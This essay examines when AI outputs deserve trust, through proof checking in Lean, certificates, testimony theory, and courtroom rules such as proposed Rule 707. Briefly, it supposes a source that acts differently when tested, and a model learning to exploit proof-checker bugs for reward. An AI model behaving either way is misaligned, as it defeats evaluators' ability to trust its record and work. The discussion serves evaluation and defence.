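A source's aims matter more if it can tell when someone is checking. It could then do very well on tests and behave differently elsewhere, so its answers to the checked questions would be weak evidence about the rest. Testers can make this harder by checking a random sample of ordinary questions after the source has answered them. This doesn't help with questions that nobody can ever check. For those, knowing that the source was trying to be accurate would help a lot, though it is hard to see how anyone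 could be sure of it.

### Two proposals for justified reliance

Two frameworks from 2026 set out what an AI system needs besides a good score. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (March 2026), Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues discuss AI systems that gather, judge and spread information with little supervision. They ask for demonstrable competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behavior. They also want these systems to serve people's own goals in seeking knowledge, with support from institutions, for example through technical records of where information came from.

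The August framework, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, starts from one user deciding whether to rely on one output, in work such as medicine or law. It takes accuracy for granted and adds three conditions:

- Epistemic humility means that the system shows where its reliability runs out, tells the user what to do about it, and keeps doing so when she questions it.
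- Epistemic access means that she can see which evidence supports which claim, and can challenge the output.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice means that the system treats her as someone with relevant knowledge and doesn't dismiss her experience.

Karnatak and colleagues hold that all three are necessary and that more of one can't make up for a lack of another.

Neither framework requires the system to aim at truth. Marchal and colleagues cite Goldman for the view that a system can yield justified outputs without any intention, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. Karnatak and colleagues judge a system by how its outputs function, without assuming that it believes or knows anything. Testers can therefore look for "humility", in their sense, in the text, though it isn't the same as expressing doubt. A model misreports its limits if it suspends judgment about 2 + 2 after an argument about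 its training data, or if it invents a birthday.

The frameworks differ most over how much a record of accuracy can establish. Marchal and colleagues require a demonstration of competence, and a good record on relevant questions would provide much of it. For Karnatak and colleagues, a lawyer with an accurate research tool must also be able to open a cited case and check whether it supports the claim. This requirement is sensible because the record shows how often such citations are right, but she has to open the case to find out whether this one is.

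Inspecting the sources seems too strong a condition for all justified reliance, even in serious work. If a system had been right 999 times in 1,000 on one kind of dosage question, a doctor in an emergency would have good grounds to use its answer without inspecting the sources. Resistance to epistemic injustice only partly overlaps with accuracy. A diagnostic program that discounts a patient's account of her pain loses evidence and will probably make more mistakes. But Karnatak and colleagues would object to how it treated her even if the diagnosis were right, and an accuracy score would not measure that treatment.

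## A proof that a computer can check

8051 equals 83 × 97. A reader who doubts this can multiply the two numbers, and the result settles the matter no matter whether a mathematician, a chatbot or a roll of the dice proposed them. Finding the factors takes more work. Someone who divides 8051 by each prime in turn reaches 83 on the twenty-third attempt.

Together, 83 and 97 are a certificate for the claim that 8051 isn't prime. A certificate is extra information that lets a reader verify a claim without relying on its producer. Some certificates take longer to check. To show that 8053 *is* prime, someone could list the remainders from dividing it by each of the 24 primes up to 89, none of which is zero. The reader would have to redo 24 divisions and know why the list can stop there. (If 8053 had two factors, the smaller one couldn't exceed its square root, which is about 89.7.)

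Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, discuss a certificate produced with a language model, a list of points that form a large cap set. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. In 2023, researchers had a model write programs that construct such sets, scored the results and gave the better programs back to the model to improve. They found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Any two points determine the only third point that would break the rule, so a reader can check the list by confirming that this third point is missing for each of the 130,816 pairs. The list proves that a cap set of 512 points exists, but not that it is the largest possible.

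A good enough check makes even a very unreliable source useful. Suppose a model produces 100 million proofs, of which only 1% are right, and the check passes every correct proof and one in a million wrong ones. It will pass a million correct proofs and about 99 wrong ones, so 99.99% of the proofs that pass are right.

### How Lean checks a proof

Most proofs are long arguments that mathematicians check by reading. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, because no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean, a programming language and proof checker introduced in 2013, moves much of this work to a computer. Here is a short example:

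```
def Composite (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ a b : Nat, a > 1 ∧ b > 1 ∧ a * b = n

theorem composite_8051 : Composite 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide, by decide, by decide⟩
```

The first two lines define a number *n* as composite if it is the product of two whole numbers that are both greater than 1. The next line states the theorem, that 8051 is composite. The last line is the proof, which gives the numbers 83 and 97 and tells Lean to check each of the three conditions by calculation. If someone changed 97 to 98, the product would be 8134 and Lean would report an error.

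Lean expands these instructions into a more detailed proof. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step and accepts it only if it follows by the rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe this design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". Other parts of Lean help people find proofs, and a language model may write an entire proof, but their mistakes can't get a false theorem accepted if the kernel works properly. A proof of a theorem about all whole numbers covers every one of them, whereas running a program tests only the inputs someone tries.

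### What Lean leaves to the reader

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what a reader thinks it does. Suppose the definition above had left out the requirement that both factors be greater than 1. Then the prime number 8053 would count as composite because it equals 1 × 8053, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that it is composite.

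The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, gives a similar example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural attempt to write this in Lean uses the type of natural numbers, which in Lean includes 0. Setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 then gives a counterexample. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove the resulting false statement. The mistake in the definition of "composite" is worse because it makes a claim easier to prove.

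An expert would notice either error in a few lines of code, but some statements are much longer. One version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. A reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what it proves. The post's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

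He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that its system proved it. This is reasonable up to a point. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a wrong definition had left a group off, the statement would be false and no proof would exist. But if a definition were too loose and let groups onto the list that don't belong there, the statement could still be true and provable, but weaker than the real theorem.

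Readers also need to know which axioms a proof uses, since someone could add a theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean has a command that lists the axioms, which makes this trick easy to catch. The list can also change for innocent reasons. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website checked its own 26 Lean files using the Xena Project's questions. The newest release of Lean listed an extra axiom for eight theorems because it had found a different proof of a routine fact. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

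### Whether the checker is sound

The kernel is a program, and programs have bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding them, and cites two reports on kernel bugs from August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof with five different programs.

Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close supervision by the computer scientist Joachim Breitner, and also proved it consistent. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory is inconsistent. The official Lean kernel checked this proof, which seems a little circular. But a bug in the official kernel would matter only if it affected this proof, and the other kernels can check the proof as well.

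A consistency proof for con-leche doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, because the two languages' compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug. Both versions use the same method, though, so they would share any flaw in the theory behind it.

A producer's aim can matter when a checker has bugs. The earlier calculation assumed that the checker passes one wrong proof in a million, whoever submits it. But if developers reward a model whenever the checker accepts its proof, a proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a correct one. The model might learn to produce the rare wrong proof that passes and submit it repeatedly. Developers can reduce this risk by rechecking its proofs with a kernel they didn't use in training.

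### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

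About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena Project. No proof checker had accepted the faulty argument, so the withdrawals aren't evidence against Lean. OpenAI had also warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

The withdrawals aren't much evidence in Lean's favor either. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so even if formal checking made no difference, a faulty paper would have a 55% chance of lacking it, and three independent faulty papers would have a 17% chance of all lacking it. The three withdrawn papers shared one error, so they count for little more than a single case. A better reason to expect Lean to catch a sign error is that a step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the one before, so the kernel would reject it.

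Within a day, people had found errors in three of the roughly 400 papers without code, or less than 1%. The true share of wrong papers could be higher, because this figure leaves out any errors that nobody found in that time.

A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Of the 290 theorems in the release that came with code, about 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. For example, paper 194 offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture, so the code doesn't prove the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. According to the Xena post, nobody had yet systematically run all the recommended tests on the release, though the post's author had no reason to expect any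 of them to fail.

### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Certificates can also support claims about the past. Much of the web's security depends on a US standard, adopted in 2000, that specifies elliptic curves, which are equations used for digital signatures and encryption. Each curve has a published "seed", a 160-bit number that is put through a scrambling function to determine part of the equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying how it had chosen them, and some people suspected it had picked curves with a secret weakness. The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made the seeds from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

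Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, that "it's just timestamps". The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote his own program to check this explanation. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the procedure, which starts from the time in seconds since the beginning of 1970. A standard random number generator called drand48 turns this number into a stream of bytes. Each group of 20 bytes is a candidate seed, and the procedure rejects those that don't give a valid curve. When the starting number is 871696354 (01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997), the 1,842nd candidate is the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves.

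Anyone with the procedure can check those two numbers, and the resulting seed is very unlikely to match the published one by coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contained about 63 million seconds, so trying 10,000 candidates for each second gives about 6 × 10¹¹ candidates, compared with about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. If the published seed had come from somewhere else, the chance that any candidate would match it would be less than 1 in 10³⁶. The same procedure produces the seeds of the four other curves that Valsorda lists from the standard.

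The computation shows that this generator produces the seeds when it starts from these numbers. The numbers all correspond to dates between May 1997 and April 1998, which suggests that someone ran the program at those times, but a person could have typed in any number. The computation doesn't show who ran the program or why people remembered a joke, and nobody could check that recollection by running a program. Valsorda also found about twice as many acceptable seeds as the standards published, and he couldn't work out why the rest were skipped.

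Ruling out a secret weakness takes a further argument. Valsorda supposes that the NSA could choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, which would give it about a billion (2³⁰) choices. The method that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described for planting a weak curve needed about 2⁷⁰ choices, so the discovery rules it out. But a billion choices would be plenty if, say, one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA. The main reason to doubt this is that cryptographers have studied these curves for more than 25 years without finding a weakness.

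### Warrant from the source and from the check

The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that a computer's output can give people a reason to believe a theorem even if they haven't studied the computer's track record. His example was the four color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 with a program that worked through 1,834 cases, took more than a month and produced a proof too long for anyone to check by hand. Thomas Tymoczko had argued that our knowledge of the theorem therefore depends on the empirical premise that carefully written programs are reliable, much as a scientist's findings depend on laboratory equipment.

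Duede and Davey explain Burge's answer by comparing the computer with memory. A mathematician in the middle of a proof remembers that she has already proved a lemma. She doesn't test her memory first or mention it in her paper. Burge holds that she is entitled to rely on it unless she has some reason for doubt, because memory is one of the resources reasoning uses. He thinks a computer carrying out Appel and Haken's reasoning is also such a resource, unlike a thermometer. We may therefore accept its intelligible printouts as true unless we learn, for example, that it was malfunctioning.

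This extends Burge's theory of testimony, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* sets out in three steps. Intelligible words are a sign of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and we can rely on rational sources to present the truth. Burge first held that testimony could give a warrant with no empirical element. He later rejected this view because a hearer has to perceive the words, but he still thinks she is entitled to believe them by default.

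Language models weaken the link between intelligible words and a source that presents the truth. DeepSeek-V3 gave three intelligible dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, all of them wrong. A reader who knows this has a defeater, a reason not to accept such answers by default. Burge discusses a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can understand. A strong track record would give us an inductive reason to believe the genius, but not the kind of warrant that Appel and Haken have. Duede and Davey think that language models are in the same position. They propose attaching a proof checker that works through each step as a person would. Our knowledge would then come from the checker, and we wouldn't have to understand the model.

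A belief based on a source's word and a belief based on a check can be undermined by different evidence. Suppose two people believe a theorem, one because a respected mathematician announced it and the other because she ran the proof through Lean. Learning that the mathematician is a fraud would take away only the first person's reason to believe it, while learning of a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, would take away only the second's. The check moves reliance from the proof's author to a program that people can study and replace.

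*A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) attributes two default entitlements to Burge's hearer: to "rely on her understanding" and to "rely on the rationality of her source". A proof checker replaces the source's rationality, but the reader still has to understand the statement. If she doesn't notice that the definition of "composite" admits every number, she will misunderstand what was proved, even if the checker's kernel is perfect.

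Whether Burge or Tymoczko is right makes little difference to someone deciding whether to believe a theorem. Burge would treat the kernel bugs of August 2026 as defeaters, and Tymoczko would treat them as evidence about an instrument, but both would have reason to recheck the proof with another kernel.

Many people can't run the check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. The Xena post's author tried to compile it, but his computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof. He succeeded after the company lent him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Readers without such a machine have to trust someone else's report that the code compiles, although they can choose whom to trust.

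### Why certificates are rare

Few everyday claims have certificates. The factors of 8051 prove that it is composite because a reader can check them without any information beyond the page. Whether a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead depends on the sample, and anyone could write that a lead-free sample contains that amount and include an equally convincing laboratory log. The log is useful only to a reader who has some reason to think it records a real test.

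Records of the past usually have the same limitation. A scan of the council minutes would be good evidence of who was mayor of a small town in 1924, but the reader would still rely on the clerk who wrote them and on whoever made the scan. The seeds were unusual because a simple program could reproduce them exactly and almost nothing else could have, whereas no program can work out a mayor's name from the date of the election.

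## Text that no one answers for, in the classroom and in court

When a claim has no certificate, readers usually rely on someone's word for it. A laboratory report on lead is signed, so a client who doubts the figure knows whom to call. Some philosophers think that having someone answer for the figure affects what the client should believe, as well as who pays if it is wrong. They object that no one answers for a machine's text in this way, which would be true even if the machine were right 99 times in 100.

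### What a speaker's word adds

Suppose a mechanic tells a customer that her brakes are safe. According to the assurance view of testimony, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Richard Moran, the main thing he has done is give her his word. He has made himself responsible for the truth of what he said, and that gives her a reason to believe him. If he is wrong, she can demand an explanation, and if a friend asks how she knows, she can send the friend to him. She could also treat his remark as evidence, like a squeal from the wheels, and ask how often brakes have worked after he said such things, but on the assurance view this leaves out the responsibility he took on. If he had mumbled the same words in his sleep, she might have had some evidence about the brakes but no assurance.

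Lackey, who thinks hearers learn from a speaker's words, objects that eavesdroppers learn too. The mechanic has promised nothing to a second customer listening from behind a partition, but she seems to have just as good a reason to think the brakes are safe. An assurance also doesn't help much if the mechanic is sincere but incompetent. A defender of the view can reply that only the first customer may demand an explanation. That is a real difference in what the mechanic owes each customer, but it doesn't affect how likely the brakes are to work.

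### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, apply a similar idea to machines. They start from the common view that a machine can't be morally responsible for anything. They argue that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can imagine that person feeling remorse. We recognize remorse in faces and bodies, and nobody can say what it would look like in a machine that resembles a filing cabinet. They add that readers may reject this reason as long as they accept the conclusion.

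The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to defending the claim with reasons and accepting what follows from it. Someone who claims that an object is pure copper has to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminum. The commitments extend to behavior, so a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave doesn't grasp what he is saying.

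If asserting requires responsibility and machines can't be responsible, then they can't assert anything, and their outputs aren't testimony. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output is "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for it.

This last step is hard to reconcile with an example they take from Brandom. He imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. The parrot asserts nothing, but Brandom allows us to infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a photocell. Suppose its owner shows it 100 red cards and 100 others, and it squawks at 95 of the red ones and 5 of the others. If half the cards in the next pack are red, she can be 95% sure that a card is red when the parrot squawks at it, even though nobody has vouched for the parrot.

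Sparrow and Flenady could answer that the parrot's owner takes responsibility for her own conclusion. They write that a person may watch a machine's outputs, decide that the outputs track something, and be responsible for the beliefs she forms. But this is also true of someone who reads tree rings or a barometer, so it doesn't distinguish machines from any other evidence. If they mean that someone other than the reader has to vouch for the outputs, the parrot's owner is a counterexample.

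They also set a fairly modest standard for vouching. It may be enough that the person who vouches has observed the machine's reliability over time and that her peers respect her judgment, even if she doesn't understand how the machine works. A community can later withdraw its approval, much as judges can revise a precedent. So the kind of record that a tester would collect is central to their theory.

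Sparrow and Flenady's theory adds most when a mistake comes to light. If someone relied on a machine and was wrong, "the machine said so" may excuse her, but it doesn't justify the claim. An institution may also make people answer for outputs they couldn't check. For example, a nurse may have to sign a diagnosis from a program she can't examine. Sparrow and Flenady are right that this can be unjust. They also argue that a machine's good record doesn't settle whether to use it. If police rely on a program's predictions to arrest members of a minority they have long policed too heavily, other people should have a say besides the experts who can confirm the program's accuracy.

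Responsibility can also improve accuracy. Suppose a program writes 1,000 summaries of drug interactions and 100 are wrong. A pharmacist who must answer for them reads each one and discards 80 of the wrong ones. About 98% of the remaining 920 are right. If she had signed them all without reading them, patients would know whom to blame for errors, but only 90% of the summaries would be right.

In *Cut the bullshit*, Flenady and Sparrow (2025) call chatbot output bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, but accept that it may be right most of the time and can play a part in justifying beliefs. This seems to concede more than *The Testimony Gap* allows, where they hold that machine outputs "in-and-of-themselves" give no reason to believe anything. The two claims are consistent if an output becomes a reason only when combined with something else, such as a person's knowledge of the machine's record. But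 most evidence needs such background, as the stones on the Welsh hillside did. On this reading, Flenady and Sparrow should drop the phrase "evidentially worthless" and keep their claim about who must answer for mistakes.

### Students who must vouch for their tutor

*Cut the bullshit* mainly argues against the idea that university students may use a chatbot as a tutor or collaborator if they take responsibility for its accuracy. Flenady and Sparrow call this perverse. A student who could already tell whether an explanation of inflation was correct would have little need for a tutor.

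They compare the problem to Plato's worry about writing. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that a written text can't defend itself and always needs its "father", the author, to help it. Universities deal with this by putting authors' names on texts and training students to assess what they read. Readers may never get a reply from an author, but they know who is supposed to give one. Chatbots produce text that has no such person behind it, and the university then makes a student, who is still a beginner, answer for it.

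Iizuka's model of how readers filter a chatbot's statements shows that making a beginner sign for the result gives little protection. Suppose the chatbot is right 90% of the time. If a lecturer sorts true statements from false ones correctly 90% of the time, about 99% of the beliefs she ends up with will be true. If a beginner sorts no better than a coin toss, 90% of her beliefs will be true, the same as if she had believed everything.

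Someone else could vouch for the tutor, however. A department could give it 300 questions from the course, have lecturers grade the answers, publish the error rate for each topic and repeat the test after every update. This would seem to meet the requirement in *The Testimony Gap* for a suitably qualified person. The beginner could then rely on the tutor for topics where it did well, for the same reason she relies on a textbook her lecturer chose. So the argument is strong against making students the guarantors, but weaker against using the tutor at all.

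Flenady and Sparrow also want human teachers because they think students come to care about a discipline's standards when a teacher holds them to those standards and lets them question her. If students write with a machine and a machine grades the result, they may stop feeling that they owe anyone an accurate essay. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. They cite research in which students who felt apathetic about their degrees were more likely to rely on ChatGPT uncritically, but the apathy may have led to the reliance rather than resulted from it. They describe the evidence on engagement as ambivalent, and they don't propose a ban.

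In *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism*, Plate and Hutson (2025) reply that people have learned for centuries from tools that aren't agents. They also accuse Flenady and Sparrow of romanticizing universities, where teaching is often impersonal and demand is growing faster than resources. They think checking a chatbot's work develops students' critical thinking instead of burdening them.

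The point about tools is right for an abacus or a compass, and it refutes the view that only a moral agent can help us learn. It's less convincing for textbooks and encyclopedias, because their authors and publishers can correct the next edition. Whether checking is good practice depends on what the student can check. A second-year student can learn a lot by running a chatbot's code or opening the article it cites, but a beginner gains little from reading over a plausible paragraph about inflation. The reply about impersonal universities is stronger. A student in a lecture hall with 500 others may have a professor who is accountable in principle but never answers her questions, so her realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no tutor.

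### A separate category for machine testimony

One could also keep the ordinary concept of testimony for people and introduce another for machines. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, develops his earlier idea of technology-based belief in this way. AI-testimony has to meet three conditions:

- It states a proposition, or the audience can infer one from it.
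- An AI generated the content and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
- Receiving it is similar to receiving the same information from a person.

Freiman's example of a machine that gives AI-testimony is Helen, a virtual assistant that answered questions about Covid-19. Using World Health Organization data, it could report that 2,414,347,324 vaccine doses had been given as of June 21, 2021, although nobody had written that sentence or decided to send it. A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads doesn't give AI-testimony, and neither does a phone that reads a brother's text message aloud, because a person wrote the words.

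Freiman holds the people and institutions behind the program responsible for such sentences, but he acknowledges the "problem of many hands". When hundreds of people have contributed to a product, it may be impossible to say who is to blame for a false sentence. He leaves open how to divide the responsibility.

His category describes a real class of outputs, but his definition counts too much as knowledge. Under it, a person obtains knowledge through AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the proposition is true. If DeepSeek-V3 had followed its three wrong guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday with a lucky fourth, the definition would count its user as knowing the date. The definition needs a further condition about how reliable the source is, or what evidence the user has of its reliability. Similarity to a human speaker can't replace that condition, because a soothing voice doesn't make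 the date it gives any more likely to be right.

### A counterexample and a veteran's memory

Another objection, which circulated online in 2025, concerns text that people generate with a model and publish as their own. Identical texts can be produced in very different ways, and readers often have reason to care how. When a person asserts something publicly, she stakes some of her reputation on it, and others can track how often she is right, ask what she meant, and watch her change her mind. If she copied the text from a chatbot without much thought, she may have no idea why it includes a particular claim, which would be a problem even if every sentence were true.

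Some readers replied that they mostly want to know whether a text matches the world. One of them compared two imaginary posts. One post is a 2,000-digit number that anyone can verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, and the other is a collection of first-person accounts of human rights abuses in the Vietnam War, supposedly gathered by interviewing veterans in nursing homes. If a model turns out to have written both, the number is worth as much as before, but the accounts are worth nothing.

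The Collatz conjecture concerns a simple procedure. Take a positive whole number, halve it if it's even, and triple it and add 1 if it's odd. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17 and so on, reaching 1 after 16 steps. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. A number whose sequence came back to itself without passing through 1 would be a counterexample, and a reader could confirm this by doing the arithmetic. (A number whose sequence grew forever would also be a counterexample, but no amount of arithmetic alone could show that it never came back down.)

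A reader can't go back and see what a veteran saw in 1968, so if generated text replaces the veteran's testimony, part of what she loses is ordinary evidence. A model asked for ten accounts of soldiers killing prisoners can write ten whether or not the killings happened, so the accounts are not evidence that they did. A model trained on real testimony might describe the war in general fairly accurately, but that wouldn't show that a particular village burned.

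She also has no one to question. An interviewer can ask a veteran which road he was on and who else was there, then compare his answers with military records. An account of abuse matters partly because a person chose to tell it. If a model's invented account happened to match a real veteran's memory word for word, he still wouldn't have been heard.

Other kinds of text fall between these two:

| Text | What can support it without an author | What the reader loses |
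|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to a conjecture | The reader's own calculation | Almost nothing |
| Summary of a public document | The document itself | The assurance that someone has read it |
| Answer to a kind of question that testers have checked | The source's record | Someone to explain a mistake |
| Report of something only one person saw | Usually very little | The connection to the event |
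| Promise or apology | Nothing | Its point |

The order depends on where the content comes from, regardless of who or what typed the words. If a program accurately transcribes a veteran's spoken account, the transcript is still his account, but any vivid detail the program adds has no support. A person can restore some of the missing support by adding a sentence of her own, such as "A chatbot wrote this summary, and I compared it with the document." That sentence is her testimony, and her claim to have made the comparison can be true or false.

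A working group of the UK's Civil Justice Council has recommended a similar distinction for civil courts in England and Wales. According to Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, witnesses of fact would have to declare that no AI tool generated or influenced the substance of their statements. The declaration wouldn't ban any tool. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reports a fear that such tools may "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence". For pleadings and written arguments, the group thought lawyers' existing professional duties were sufficient. The distinction makes sense because a judge can look up the cases a lawyer cites but can't check a witness's memory that way.

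### Machines and the hearsay rule

American courts have long had rules about relying on statements by people who aren't in court to testify. If a witness testifies that her neighbor told her the red car ran the light, and a lawyer offers this to prove that it did, the neighbor's statement is hearsay. Courts generally exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the neighbor about where he was standing or whether he dislikes the driver.

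An article from Pace University explains why this rule doesn't fit machines. Under the federal rules, only a person can make a hearsay statement. Breathalyzer readings and GPS logs therefore aren't hearsay, and courts usually treat other machine output the same way. Many of the exceptions also assume a human speaker. For example, courts may admit what someone blurted out during a startling event because shock leaves little time to invent a story, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot.

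This leaves a gap when a witness with no technical knowledge repeats what a chatbot told her. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum 2026) recommends an article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. No rule of evidence squarely prevents this. Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, which would exclude some of them and admit others under the existing framework. His proposal gives the right result in the officer's case, but he would have to explain which exceptions can apply to a source that has no memory to test and no motive to lie.

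### Proposed Rule 707

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) also thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. It instead considers the problem closer to that of expert witnesses, whose methods may be unreliable in ways a jury can't see. Rule 702 already requires courts to examine experts' methods, and it covers AI that an expert uses to reach her conclusions. But it doesn't clearly cover output that a party presents without an expert, such as a facial recognition match presented by an employee who only "pressed the button".

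Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to such output. The party offering it would have to show that it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. None of these requirements concerns intent. The court would have to find that the method is more likely than not reliable, which is a stricter test than finding that it is right more often than not.

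The committee's draft notes also tell judges to consider whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances similar enough to the case. This matters because a match can be almost certainly right in one case and almost certainly wrong in another, even with the same program and error rate. Suppose a facial recognition program wrongly matches one innocent face in 10,000 and nearly always recognizes the right man. If other evidence gives an even chance that the defendant is the man in a photograph, a match makes it about 99.99% likely that he is. But if the police found the defendant by running the photograph through a database of a million faces, they should expect about 100 false matches. With no other evidence, the chance that he is the right man is then at most about 1%.

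The first version of the rule drew more than 70 written comments, and the committee heard testimony at two hearings. Some commenters thought it was too early for a rule. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Critics also feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

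In *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), a past chair of the Florida Bar's Business Law Section raises a more basic objection. He argues that AI outputs are neither testimony nor human opinion, so the rules for expert witnesses are the wrong model. They may not be testimony, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because a court can ask whether a method works without treating the machine using it as a witness.

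Some commenters wanted a human expert to support AI evidence in every case, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The committee's revised draft would ordinarily require an expert but would let courts accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It would also require advance notice to the other side. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party offering the evidence hasn't shown the method to be reliable. An expert could still overcome this problem by explaining how developers trained the system and showing, for instance through validation studies, that it rarely errs.

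Under this compromise, lawyers can again question a person, though mainly about the method. A jury may later see the output without the expert, and the committee worries that it will be hard to attack and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Testing can make up for part of the missing cross-examination. Lawyers can test a program on 1,000 pairs of photographs, whereas they can't show a witness the same accident 1,000 times in different light. They need access to the program to do this, so under the draft notes judges should consider whether the opposing side and independent evaluators have it.

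Rule 707 is not in force. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to send the revised draft for public comment and planned to consult technical experts in the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The symposium scheduled for October 2026 was to consider whether the rule was necessary. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Until some rule passes, a judge has to assess the officer's testimony about ChatGPT under rules written for other purposes.

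### Judges who consult language models

Some judges and lawyers have proposed using language models to decide what legal texts mean. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has asked models about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained" in cases before him. The lawyer Adam Unikowsky has given Claude entire case files and asked it to write the court's opinion.

In January 2026, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein argued in *Generative Misinterpretation* that such uses must bridge two gaps, and that better reliability, by which they mean consistent and reproducible results, would bridge only one. They found that small changes to a model, its settings or the wording of a question could reverse the model's answer, often changing who would win the case. They compare this to a survey of one person by an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. If 100 reasonable wordings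 of a question produced 60 answers for the insurer and 40 for the customer, a judge who asked once would see only one confident answer.

The other gap, which they call epistemic, concerns whether the method measures what it is supposed to. Their example is a survey that asks breakfast cereal buyers how hot the surface of the sun is. Even with a huge sample and the same result every time, the survey would measure only what those people believe about the sun.

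Part of this gap concerns accuracy, and testing could narrow it. If "ordinary meaning" is how English speakers understand a word, researchers can compare a model's answers with theirs. Grimmelman and colleagues discuss trademark surveys, which courts have come to accept, as an example of what a new method has to do to gain acceptance. If a model matched careful surveys on hundreds of words, courts could reasonably use it to help with the next one.

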